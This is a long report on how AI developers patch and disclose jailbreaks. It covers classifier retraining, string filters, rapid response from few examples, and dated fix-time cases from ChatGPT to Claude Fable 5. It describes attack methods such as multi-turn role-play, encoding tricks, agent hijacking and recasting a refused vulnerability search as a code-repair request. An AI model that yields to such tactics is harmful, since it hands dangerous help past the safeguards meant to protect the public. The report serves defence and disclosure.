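OpenAI took down Pliny's shared version of GPT-4o within hours, but anyone could still paste his published prompt into ChatGPT. Besides banning an account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, move it to a stricter setting or cut off only its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity features. Thousands of people may reach a model through one company's app, so OpenAI lets companies label each user's requests. It can then act against one person without blocking the app's other users.

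A string filter rejects any message that contains a distinctive phrase from a known jailbreak. It needs no training, but attackers can evade it by changing the phrase. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of prompts from 2023 for a few stock phrases common in universal jailbreaks. The search returned 318 prompts, of which 223 were universal jailbreaks. They found 715 more by reading another 1,320 prompts by hand, so the phrases had picked out only 24% of the universal jailbreaks found. A developer would use more phrases, but each extra phrase can also block harmless messages.

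Developers can also add a warning to the system prompt. This is quick, but it is effective only if the model follows the warning, and many jailbreaks work by getting a model to disregard its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists rapid updates as a benefit of keeping rules in the system message. Those rules cover when the model must ask a user before it acts on a computer, so this is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

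A developer can retrain a safety classifier without changing the main model, which Piet and colleagues argue is the classifier's main advantage. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, and they write that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 in June 2026 was an improved classifier.

Further training can make the model itself refuse the attack. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) proposes a system that does this continuously by storing each jailbreak it detects together with a refusal, then training the model on these pairs. The system also mixes in ordinary questions and answers so that the model doesn't become too cautious. Training can change a model's behaviour on any subject, so the developer has to repeat many of its tests before releasing the updated model.

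A new model can include everything the developer learned from attacks on the old one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts in its fixed jailbreak test, while Sol refused 5.8%. The test consists of attacks on earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score doesn't show how it performs in ordinary use. But Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, refused 11.5%, so a newer model isn't always safer. Releasing a new model also doesn't fix the old one, which people may still be able to use.

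### Why nobody can fix open-weight copies

All these fixes depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. ChatGPT users send each message to OpenAI, which can change how it handles those messages. But someone who downloads gpt-oss can run it on their own computer. They have no account for OpenAI to remove, they write the system prompt themselves, and they can leave out any filter or classifier supplied with the model.

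The developer can publish a better version, but anyone who wants to keep using a jailbreak has a good reason to stay on the old one. Withdrawing the official download doesn't help much either, because people can share the copies they already have.

Companies that offer an open-weight model as an online service can put a classifier in front of it. That fixes the jailbreak for their service, but a blocked user can download the model instead. Anyone with a copy can also train it to stop refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. The developer's last real chance to limit misuse of these models is before release, when it can still decide what they are able to do.

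### One classifier fix, step by step

The developer of Heron, the invented model, received a jailbreak report on 6 March and announced a fix on 16 March. If the fix was a classifier, the developer could have spent those ten days as follows.

On 6 March, an employee reads the report and judges how serious it is. The report should include the whole conversation, because the next step is to reproduce the attack. For this reason, OpenAI asks its outside testers for complete records of their attacks.

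On 7 March, the staff repeat the attack several times and try it with other harmful requests to see whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal. Piet and colleagues automated this check. Their system separates the jailbreak from the harmful request, then combines it with ten other requests, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

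A classifier trained on a single prompt may learn to recognise little more than that prompt, so on 8 March the staff generate variants of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise how an attack worked and then write similar attacks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 variants for each technique.

The staff retrain the classifier on 9 March, using the variants, older attacks and many harmless requests. Retraining can be one of the shorter steps. Piet and colleagues used a single chip to train their detector, which has about 3 billion parameters and is far smaller than a leading model.

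From 10 to 13 March, the staff check how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test on 10,000 harmless requests will produce about 10 false alarms, but chance could easily make it 6 or 14, so a precise estimate requires a much larger sample. If the rate is too high, the staff can improve the training data or raise the score at which the classifier blocks a request, but raising the score lets more attacks through.

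On 14 March, the developer switches on the new classifier for a small share of users, and by 16 March everyone has it. The developer then adds the attack and its variants to a regression test, a collection of old attacks that it reruns whenever it changes the system, because a later change could make the attack work again without anyone noticing. Some fixes don't carry over to a new model. OpenAI uses classifiers that read patterns of activity inside the model instead of its text, and has to train them separately for each model because the patterns differ.

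### Rapid response from a single example

Defences meant to withstand every attack had a poor record, and people had publicly broken even some of the strongest within hours of release. Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, therefore proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class of attack after seeing a few examples.

To test this, Peng and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a classifier that checked prompts. They used six known techniques, including Crescendo, requests written in code, and prompts that a second model rewrites until one works. They gave the defender one or more successful examples of each technique, then tested it on new harmful requests that used the same techniques. They also tested it on altered versions of the techniques, such as a different code or extra misspellings, to imitate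 attackers who adjust a jailbreak after a fix.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each technique, it cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the first test and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on the altered versions. If an altered attack had worked half the time before the fix, it would now work about 3% of the time, and an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of at least one success.

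The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. Across both tests, 12% of attacks still succeeded when the classifier was retrained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when 1,000 variants per technique were added. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less consistently.

Peng and colleagues also tested two of the faster fixes. String filters written by a language model cut jailbreak success more than 15-fold on the original techniques but did noticeably worse on the altered ones. Adding a protective instruction to each user's prompt worked better than filters or retraining when there were no variants to learn from, but having variants hardly improved it. A developer could reasonably use a quick fix on the first day and replace it once the classifier is ready.

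The experiment shows that a developer needs very few examples, but it doesn't measure how many days a company would take. The altered attacks were chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the retrained classifier and design an attack to get past it. The experiment also assumes that the developer eventually finds out about successful jailbreaks, but an attacker who keeps a technique private and uses it sparingly might never supply the first example. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response is a poor safeguard where a single answer could cause great harm, because the fix would come too late.

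### Detectors that keep up with changing attacks

The six techniques in that experiment appeared all at once, but real attacks change gradually as people invent new prompts and abandon old ones. Piet and colleagues studied this gradual change using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones covering February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%.

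They then retrained a detector every week on its own classifications of that week's prompts, without any new human labels. When set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels did no better.

The method needs enough human labels at the start to work well. When the detector began with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained only monthly, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a looser setting that blocked 0.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 95.5% for a detector that never retrained.

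Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts by sampling from 76 jailbreaks on Alex Albert's website, choosing popular and fast-rising ones more often. The data therefore only approximate what people sent to chatbots. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

Weekly retraining did little against unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods that produce prompts very different from the ones people write. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. The automated check with ten harmful requests caught 51% and 79%, because it tests what a prompt does to a model, not how it is worded. It also raised more false alarms, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add new attacks to the training data.

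A regularly retrained classifier can therefore stop the jailbreaks that most people copy, but it may do little to delay the first public jailbreak of a new model if that jailbreak uses an unfamiliar technique.

Later work has mostly tried to shorten the time between a new kind of attack and the update that addresses it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an existing classifier, LlamaGuard, blocked as few as 12% of attacks that used techniques missing from its training. The paper's own system, also called AdaptiveGuard, flags inputs that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It blocked every attack in the test after a median of two updates, half as many as LlamaGuard needed under the same procedure. Both lost some accuracy on older data, though AdaptiveGuard lost less. Two updates could take anywhere from an afternoon to a month, depending on how fast the developer works.

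*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests such a system in a live product. The system monitors traffic that a small classifier has screened, looking for new jailbreaks and for kinds of harm the classifier doesn't cover. Over six rounds of updates, it dealt with three of each, mostly without human help. *DARWIN* (2026) addresses attackers who adapt. Its automated attacker develops new techniques against each retrained classifier, and the next classifier trains on the results.

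New jailbreak techniques are still not easy to catch. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a system of several cooperating AI agents, detected 93.1% of attacks at the prompt stage in tests on more than ten kinds of jailbreak, so about one in 14 got past that stage. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes new strategies as an important challenge for deployed classifiers.

### The price in blocked harmless requests

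A classifier's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Even a low rate affects many people, because harmless requests far outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is a jailbreak. That is 1,000 jailbreaks and 9,999,000 harmless requests. The table applies to these requests the accuracy that Piet and colleagues measured at two settings of their weekly retrained detector.

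| False-alarm rate | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 997 | 9,999 | 91% |
| 1% | 998 | 99,990 | 99% |

The looser setting catches one more jailbreak a day but also blocks about 90,000 more harmless requests. Even at the stricter setting, ten of every eleven blocked requests are harmless, so a developer that banned everyone whose request was blocked would mostly ban innocent people.

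Small increases in the false-alarm rate also add up over many fixes. If each fix added 0.01 percentage points, 20 fixes would block another 20,000 harmless requests a day at this volume. A developer may therefore decide to leave a minor jailbreak open.

The recent OpenAI models show the same trade-off. OpenAI reports that when SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested their biological safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted blocked, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did not allow 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. Safeguards obstruct even more legitimate work in cybersecurity, where defenders often need to show that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks.

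To address this, OpenAI gives vetted defenders a more permissive version, which completed 92% of the same tasks. That access makes a vetted account more valuable to steal, and OpenAI requires extra account security from individual members who use the permissive version. When GPT-5.6 Sol blocks an ordinary user's request, OpenAI offers an easy way to retry it on a less capable model.

### OpenAI's response programme for Astra

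In September 2026, OpenAI said its rapid-response programme works around the clock to investigate and address newly found jailbreaks of Astra.

OpenAI says it retested previously reported cyber jailbreaks, along with systematic variations on established attacks, and found no material regressions. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and is still testing them. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

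These are all the developer's claims about its own product. Astra would also still pass the ExploitBench test if a jailbreak got useful advice out of it but no working exploit. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

The programme's effect on time to patch is unknown, and OpenAI gives no target or average time for a fix. Staff on duty at night can shorten the wait before somebody reads a report, but the retraining and false-alarm checks still have to follow.

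## Fix times on record, and why few are known

Developers seldom announce when they fixed a jailbreak, so most of the dates on record come from whoever found it, a journalist or an organisation that passed on the report. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers a standard for judging fix times. It describes how an imaginary developer that patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours could argue that its safeguards are good enough. At that pace, an attacker who found a universal jailbreak might get only a few answers out of it before it stopped working.

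### Jailbreaks with a dated report

The fastest response on record was the removal of Pliny's jailbroken chatbot, "Godmode". He posted it on 29 May 2024, and OpenAI removed it a few hours later, according to Tom's Hardware. BGR quotes OpenAI as confirming that it had "taken action due to a violation of our policies".

Deleting the chatbot may not have changed the model behind it. Pliny had posted his first GPT-4o jailbreak 16 days earlier, so either that prompt still worked on 29 May or he had found another. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI patched the first prompt, but the date of the patch is unknown.

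The best-documented ordinary jailbreak is Time Bandit, which confused ChatGPT about which historical period was being discussed. The researcher Dave Kuszmar found it in November 2024. According to heise online, a German technology news site, he contacted OpenAI soon afterwards, and the company referred him to its bug-reporting platform. Another attempt, made with the news site BleepingComputer, also failed. He then went to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned and publishes notes on them.

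CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), on 30 January. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the problem but did not say when, so the fix took at most 45 days from CERT/CC's notice. If Kuszmar first wrote to OpenAI in November, the maximum is between 61 and 90 days, depending on the date. BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked with a few small changes after OpenAI had responded, so the fix was incomplete.

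CERT/CC had reproduced the jailbreak itself. In its tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt, displayed a notice that the prompt broke the usage policies, and then answered it, several times in a row. Part of the system had evidently flagged the prompt as harmful without stopping the answer, so a better detector alone might not have helped.

A second CERT/CC note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on chatbots from several companies. One of them affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices and 17 days after the last. It rated the jailbreaks low severity on their own.

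According to CERT/CC, various companies had made statements and altered their services by then. The only statement in the note is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. The note lists the status of the other six companies as unknown, so the 50 days can't be attributed to any particular company's fix.

### Security flaws in ChatGPT's agent

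The fastest fix times on record are for ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in July 2025. The testers combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and about half the time they could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

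Two security companies report similar cases. Aurascape told OpenAI on 4 August 2025 about a flaw that could have let users bypass safeguards in agent mode. It says OpenAI confirmed the flaw that day and patched it within two weeks. In June 2026, Zenity reported AgentForger, an attack that planted a hidden agent that received instructions by email. OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after the report, according to SecurityWeek.

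All three problems were at least partly in the software around the model. Engineers can often trace such a flaw to a faulty permission or a few lines of code, correct it and check the result. A jailbreak usually has no faulty line to correct, so these times are weak evidence of how fast OpenAI could fix a jailbreak.

OpenAI also fixed true jailbreaks in this period, but it hasn't given a date for each fix. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its biological safeguards, and the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led to product changes, others to better enforcement or further training of classifiers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* describes a related exercise in which 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. It also reports that red teams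 found seven universal exploits and that engineers deployed fixes before launch. The institute's work began in May and ChatGPT agent came out in July, so any pre-launch fix for a flaw the institute found took less than three months.

The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings while developing one. An ordinary user who set off as many would probably lose their account before finding a jailbreak.

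| Problem | Report or publication | Fix | Interval | Who dates the fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o jailbreak prompt | Published 13 May 2024 | Undated | Unknown | Nobody | None known |
| "Godmode" chatbot | Published 29 May 2024 | Removed the same day or the next | Hours | Tom's Hardware | None known |
| Time Bandit jailbreak | CERT/CC told OpenAI on 16 December 2024 | By 30 January 2025 | At most 45 days | CERT/CC | Still worked with small changes |
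| Two jailbreaks of several chatbots | First companies told on 6 March 2025 | By 25 April 2025 at some companies | At most 50 days | CERT/CC | None known |
| Two flaws in ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Undated | One business day | OpenAI | None known |
| Flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode | 4 August 2025 | Undated | At most two weeks | Aurascape | None known |
| AgentForger security flaw | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days | SecurityWeek | None known |

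The two ordinary jailbreaks with an upper limit on their fix time could have stopped working within a day of the report or more than a month later. The fix for Time Bandit almost certainly missed the 24-hour standard, given that there were earlier attempts to report it and altered versions still worked.

### Old jailbreaks tested again

Researchers can narrow down the date of a fix without the developer's help by trying the same jailbreak on successive versions of a model. This was easiest in 2023, when OpenAI kept several dated versions of its models available.

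*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on sensitive questions, each wrapped in a well-known jailbreak called AIM. Over those three months, OpenAI made the jailbreak much less effective on GPT-4, which went from answering 78% of the questions to 31%, but only slightly less effective on GPT-3.5, which went from 100% to 96%.

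GPT-3.5 became more resistant to jailbreaks during 2023. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from online communities and ran them on versions of the model dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November. Prompts from the major communities worked about as well on the June version as on the March one but were much less effective on the November version, so the change came at some point in the 146 days between the last two.

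Shen and colleagues then combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and the November version still refused, apparently because it was reacting to the jailbreak text regardless of the question. They suspect OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. Three prompts, all from smaller communities, still succeeded more than 80% of the time, possibly because OpenAI hadn't come across them.

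*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested versions of GPT-3.5 from the same three months and found a steadier decline. Manually written jailbreaks succeeded 77.2% of the time in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain why only one found a drop by June. In both studies, some prompts from earlier in the year still worked after eight months.

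The second study also tried a method that uses the target model to produce new jailbreak prompts. The method's success rate stayed above 80% on all three versions. OpenAI's updates had weakened prompts already in circulation but had not made new ones much harder to find.

People who shared jailbreaks adapted in the same way. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN, a popular family of prompts. The newest version worked in all 200 attempts. Older versions succeeded less often, which the paper attributes to OpenAI gradually banning them. But the paper did not compare the same prompt's results on different dates, so the older versions may have been weaker from the start.

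*JailbreakRadar* (2024) came closer to continuous monitoring by repeating a set of attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, every attack became less effective except PAIR, which writes and revises its own prompts. Results on GPT-4 were more stable, but OpenAI's GPT-4 service was then using a version from June 2023. If it used that version throughout the test, the stable results show only that an unchanged model stays equally vulnerable.

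User votes on JailbreakChat, Albert's website, are another record of which jailbreaks still worked, though a poor way to date a fix. Users could vote for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and change their votes later. Piet and colleagues treat the net count as a sign of a jailbreak's success over time. But a prompt with 1,000 net votes could stop working overnight and stay near the top of the list until hundreds of people tried it again and changed their votes.

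Retests since then have mostly been single checks by journalists and security firms. SecurityWeek couldn't reproduce a published GPT-4o jailbreak that disguised its request with encoding and emojis, and concluded that OpenAI had patched it. That is plausible, but a few attempts could also have failed by chance. SecurityWeek also reported that the security company Kela got a jailbreak already known from other chatbots to work on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL, so one company's fix evidently doesn't protect another company's new model.

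### Fixes that reach only newer models

A developer can also correct a weakness in its next model and leave the old one on sale. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (24 August 2026) describes such a case. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with ten out of ten direct requests for sexually explicit content, which Anthropic forbids. An independent researcher in the UK had also developed a role-play jailbreak that runs over several messages. It worked in five separate tests, and in a differently designed scenario it got the model to comply after it first refused. Models from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 resisted the jailbreak.

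The model complied with all ten direct requests without a jailbreak, which shows that its refusal training was weak on this subject. This result is compatible with a true compliance rate as low as about 74%, so the finding is fairly solid despite the small number of attempts. However, Begeek doesn't name the researcher or say who made the requests.

Opus 4.6 was still heavily used. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handled about 1.17 million requests to it on a single day in August. Anthropic puts sexual and romantic uses at under 0.1% of Claude conversations. If OpenRouter's traffic were similar, it would have included fewer than 1,200 such requests that day. But people who seek out an older model through another service may well differ from the average user.

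According to Begeek, Anthropic says that forbidden content ranges from benign to harmful and that it sometimes only monitors the mildest cases more closely. A jailbreak may therefore stay open because the developer considers it minor. Anthropic also argues that a gap on this subject doesn't prove similar gaps in cybersecurity or biology, which is fair because it builds its strongest classifiers for those fields. The researcher was more worried about children. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they had used Claude.

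The researcher reported the problem to Anthropic's bug bounty and emailed its user safety team, but reportedly received only automated replies. Begeek doesn't date those reports, so even the start of this interval is unknown. Anthropic lists 5 February 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Opus 4.6, according to Philipp Dubach's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The weakness could last at least 165 days after the article unless Anthropic changes the model or its filters first.

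OpenAI's models showed a milder version of this pattern in 2023. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* found that jailbreaks succeeded 38% less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 for harmful content, and 13% to 19% less often in five other categories. It found no difference in two categories. Users who got more refusals from GPT-4 could go back to GPT-3.5.

### Why the dates stay private

A bug bounty records when a report arrived, and the developer knows when it released the fix, but outsiders rarely see either date. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) attributes much of this to confidentiality terms. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI.

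They write that among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. By their account, Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant who reports a jailbreak and later sees it stop working therefore can't publish either date without permission.

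Some secrecy is justified, because a jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous until it is fixed, and even then the full prompt could help someone attack another company's model. But a statement that a developer fixed a serious jailbreak in 12 days helps no attacker, and the terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them would cover such a statement too.

Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. Because the company's weapons bounty remains closed, Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the new channel's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the US government acted against Fable 5.

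Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to the same article. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) surveyed a wider range of companies and found that only 16% specified which AI problems they did or did not accept, while 44% didn't mention AI and 39% dismissed AI reports or had no reporting channel. It also found that 27% accepted jailbreak reports, presumably as a share of the vendors with a policy on AI and not of all vendors.

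Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did in their experiment. The two sides seem to mean different things by a fix. Making a model resist unseen techniques is long-term work, but blocking a reported technique and its close variants doesn't have to be. Google would also need examples of successful attacks for its long-term work, so its reason doesn't explain why it turns detailed reports away.

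Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and users who click it get no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither lets a user describe a technique that works on many requests. Google may learn something from thousands of such clicks, but nobody outside the company could use them to tell when it learned of a particular jailbreak.

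In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. His email contained screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The jailbreak's severity is known only from his account, and xAI may have acted on the report without saying so. Any fix it made didn't solve the wider problem, because Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 the following July.

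Organisations with good contacts at the developers do somewhat better. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and in Gleave's experience the developers listen to its findings. But they also dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide by themselves when to fix it, and don't promise to act.

Developers may also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Legal scholars quoted in the article warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A list of report and fix dates would show how long the company had known about each problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it isn't evidence that any company ignored a jailbreak report to avoid liability.

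Public registers of jailbreaks don't necessarily give fix times either. Mozilla founded the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024 to reward people who find flaws in AI models. For one low-severity jailbreak of GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 2, 0DIN (2025) gives a disclosure date of 19 March 2025 and a publication date of 14 November, 240 days later. In another entry, the two dates are 146 days apart. Neither the disclosure date nor the publication date marks a fix. The second entry also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after the entry's publication date of 6 August. Someone may have found later that the jailbreak worked on the newer model, but the entry doesn't give a date for such a test.

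### Proposals for better records

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes now. Confidentiality agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but would let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Developers would keep reporting channels open all year and publish their criteria for grading severity, ideally allowing appeals to an independent expert.

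In the longer term they propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. After allowing a limited time for repairs, it would help the finder publish and pay them a reward funded by the developers. It would also publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. One drawback is that keeping the most dangerous working jailbreaks in one place would attract thieves.

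Time-to-fix statistics would have to include jailbreaks that are still unfixed, or a developer that fixed only the easy ones would look fast. Someone would also have to test variants of each reported prompt, since a developer could close cases quickly by blocking only the exact wording.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a test that a clearing house could use to check a fix. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several altered versions and gives each to a different tester. Many testers then start with a working attack, so the developer can see how well its patching works without waiting for each of them to find a jailbreak.

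Better reports would also make retests more reliable. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a standard form that includes how often the bad output appears. Testers need that rate to know how many failed attempts are enough to suggest a fix. If a jailbreak originally worked half the time, five failures in a row would be good evidence of a fix, since an unfixed jailbreak would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. If it originally worked only 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 straight failures for similar confidence.

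On 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, an open-source system through which anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI model. It is meant to send each report to everyone who needs it, but at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that people who discover flaws often don't know what to report or where.

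FLARE-AI can pass reports to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. CERT/CC can also assign a public identification number and publish a note, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This could reduce delays like the one in spring 2025, when X learned of the two shared jailbreaks 33 days after the first companies did.

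More reports through FLARE-AI would make start dates more reliable, but would not be enough to establish fix times, because the end dates would still depend on developers announcing them or somebody retesting. CERT/CC's notes on ChatGPT record when it notified OpenAI and when it published, but not when the jailbreaks stopped working.

### No visible trend

The dated cases don't show fixes becoming faster or slower. In 2023, popular jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 worked about equally well on versions 104 days apart. For the ordinary jailbreaks of 2024 and 2025, the upper limits of 45 and 50 days are based on when CERT/CC published its notes, so the actual fix times could be much shorter. Apart from Anthropic's classifier fix for Fable 5, the latest evidence is that the Opus 4.6 jailbreak was still unfixed in August 2026.

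The fix times for the agent flaws are easier to compare because OpenAI handled all three. The fixes took one business day in July 2025, up to two weeks in August 2025 and four days in June 2026. These times show no consistent trend, and because the flaws were different, the variation could reflect how difficult each one was to fix.

The record probably also leaves out the typical case. OpenAI chose to publicise its one-day fix, and Aurascape issued a press release praising the company's speed. Kuszmar and Barton-Cooper complained publicly after their reports brought no results. If a developer fixed a jailbreak in ten days, and the finder was satisfied and bound to secrecy, there would be no public record of it.

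## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak, a suspension and a fix, day by day

The jailbreak that Amazon researchers found in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is unusually well documented, because it led the US government to force the model off the market. Officials, Anthropic and journalists have dated most of the events, some to the hour. But they haven't given the day Anthropic first received the report or the day its fix was ready, so outsiders can only put limits on how long the fix took.

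### Launch and the first claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, alongside Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had repeatedly called the hacking skills of such models too dangerous for general release. The public version therefore depended heavily on its safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, and it set the classifiers to block more harmless requests than in any earlier release.

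Outside testers had also spent over 1,000 hours attacking the model in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because if testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, they would find none in 1,000 hours about 76% of the time.

Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak shortly after the release, apparently on 10 June. Anthropic disputes that he bypassed its safeguards. Its 12 June statement doesn't mention him, but it describes every potential jailbreak disclosed to the company by then as either a harmless answer or a minor finding that gave an attacker nothing specific to a Mythos-class model. If his claim is sound, the first public jailbreak came one day after release. A small error in the date would barely change that figure, because public access ended on the night of 12 June.

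Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 in the same few days. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed description of their work. Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm and wrote the piece, read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security problems. The model refused, but it repaired the code when they asked it to do that instead. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

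*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. Anthropic's description sounds more serious than Moussouris's. Anthropic says that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two accounts may describe the same output, because a script that tests a repair often has to try to trigger the flaw.

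### When Anthropic received the report

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and they place this before 11 June or early that day. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with the White House on 11 June. Their article doesn't give an exact date for the notification, and Kahn had written three days earlier that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

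Other evidence suggests that Anthropic received the report before the order. Moussouris's account implies that Anthropic had sent her the paper before the government acted, and Anthropic said in its statement on the evening of 12 June that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. Amazon can't have tested the public model before 9 June, so Anthropic most likely received the report between 9 and 11 June, and on 12 June at the latest. The start of the time to patch is therefore uncertain by about three days.

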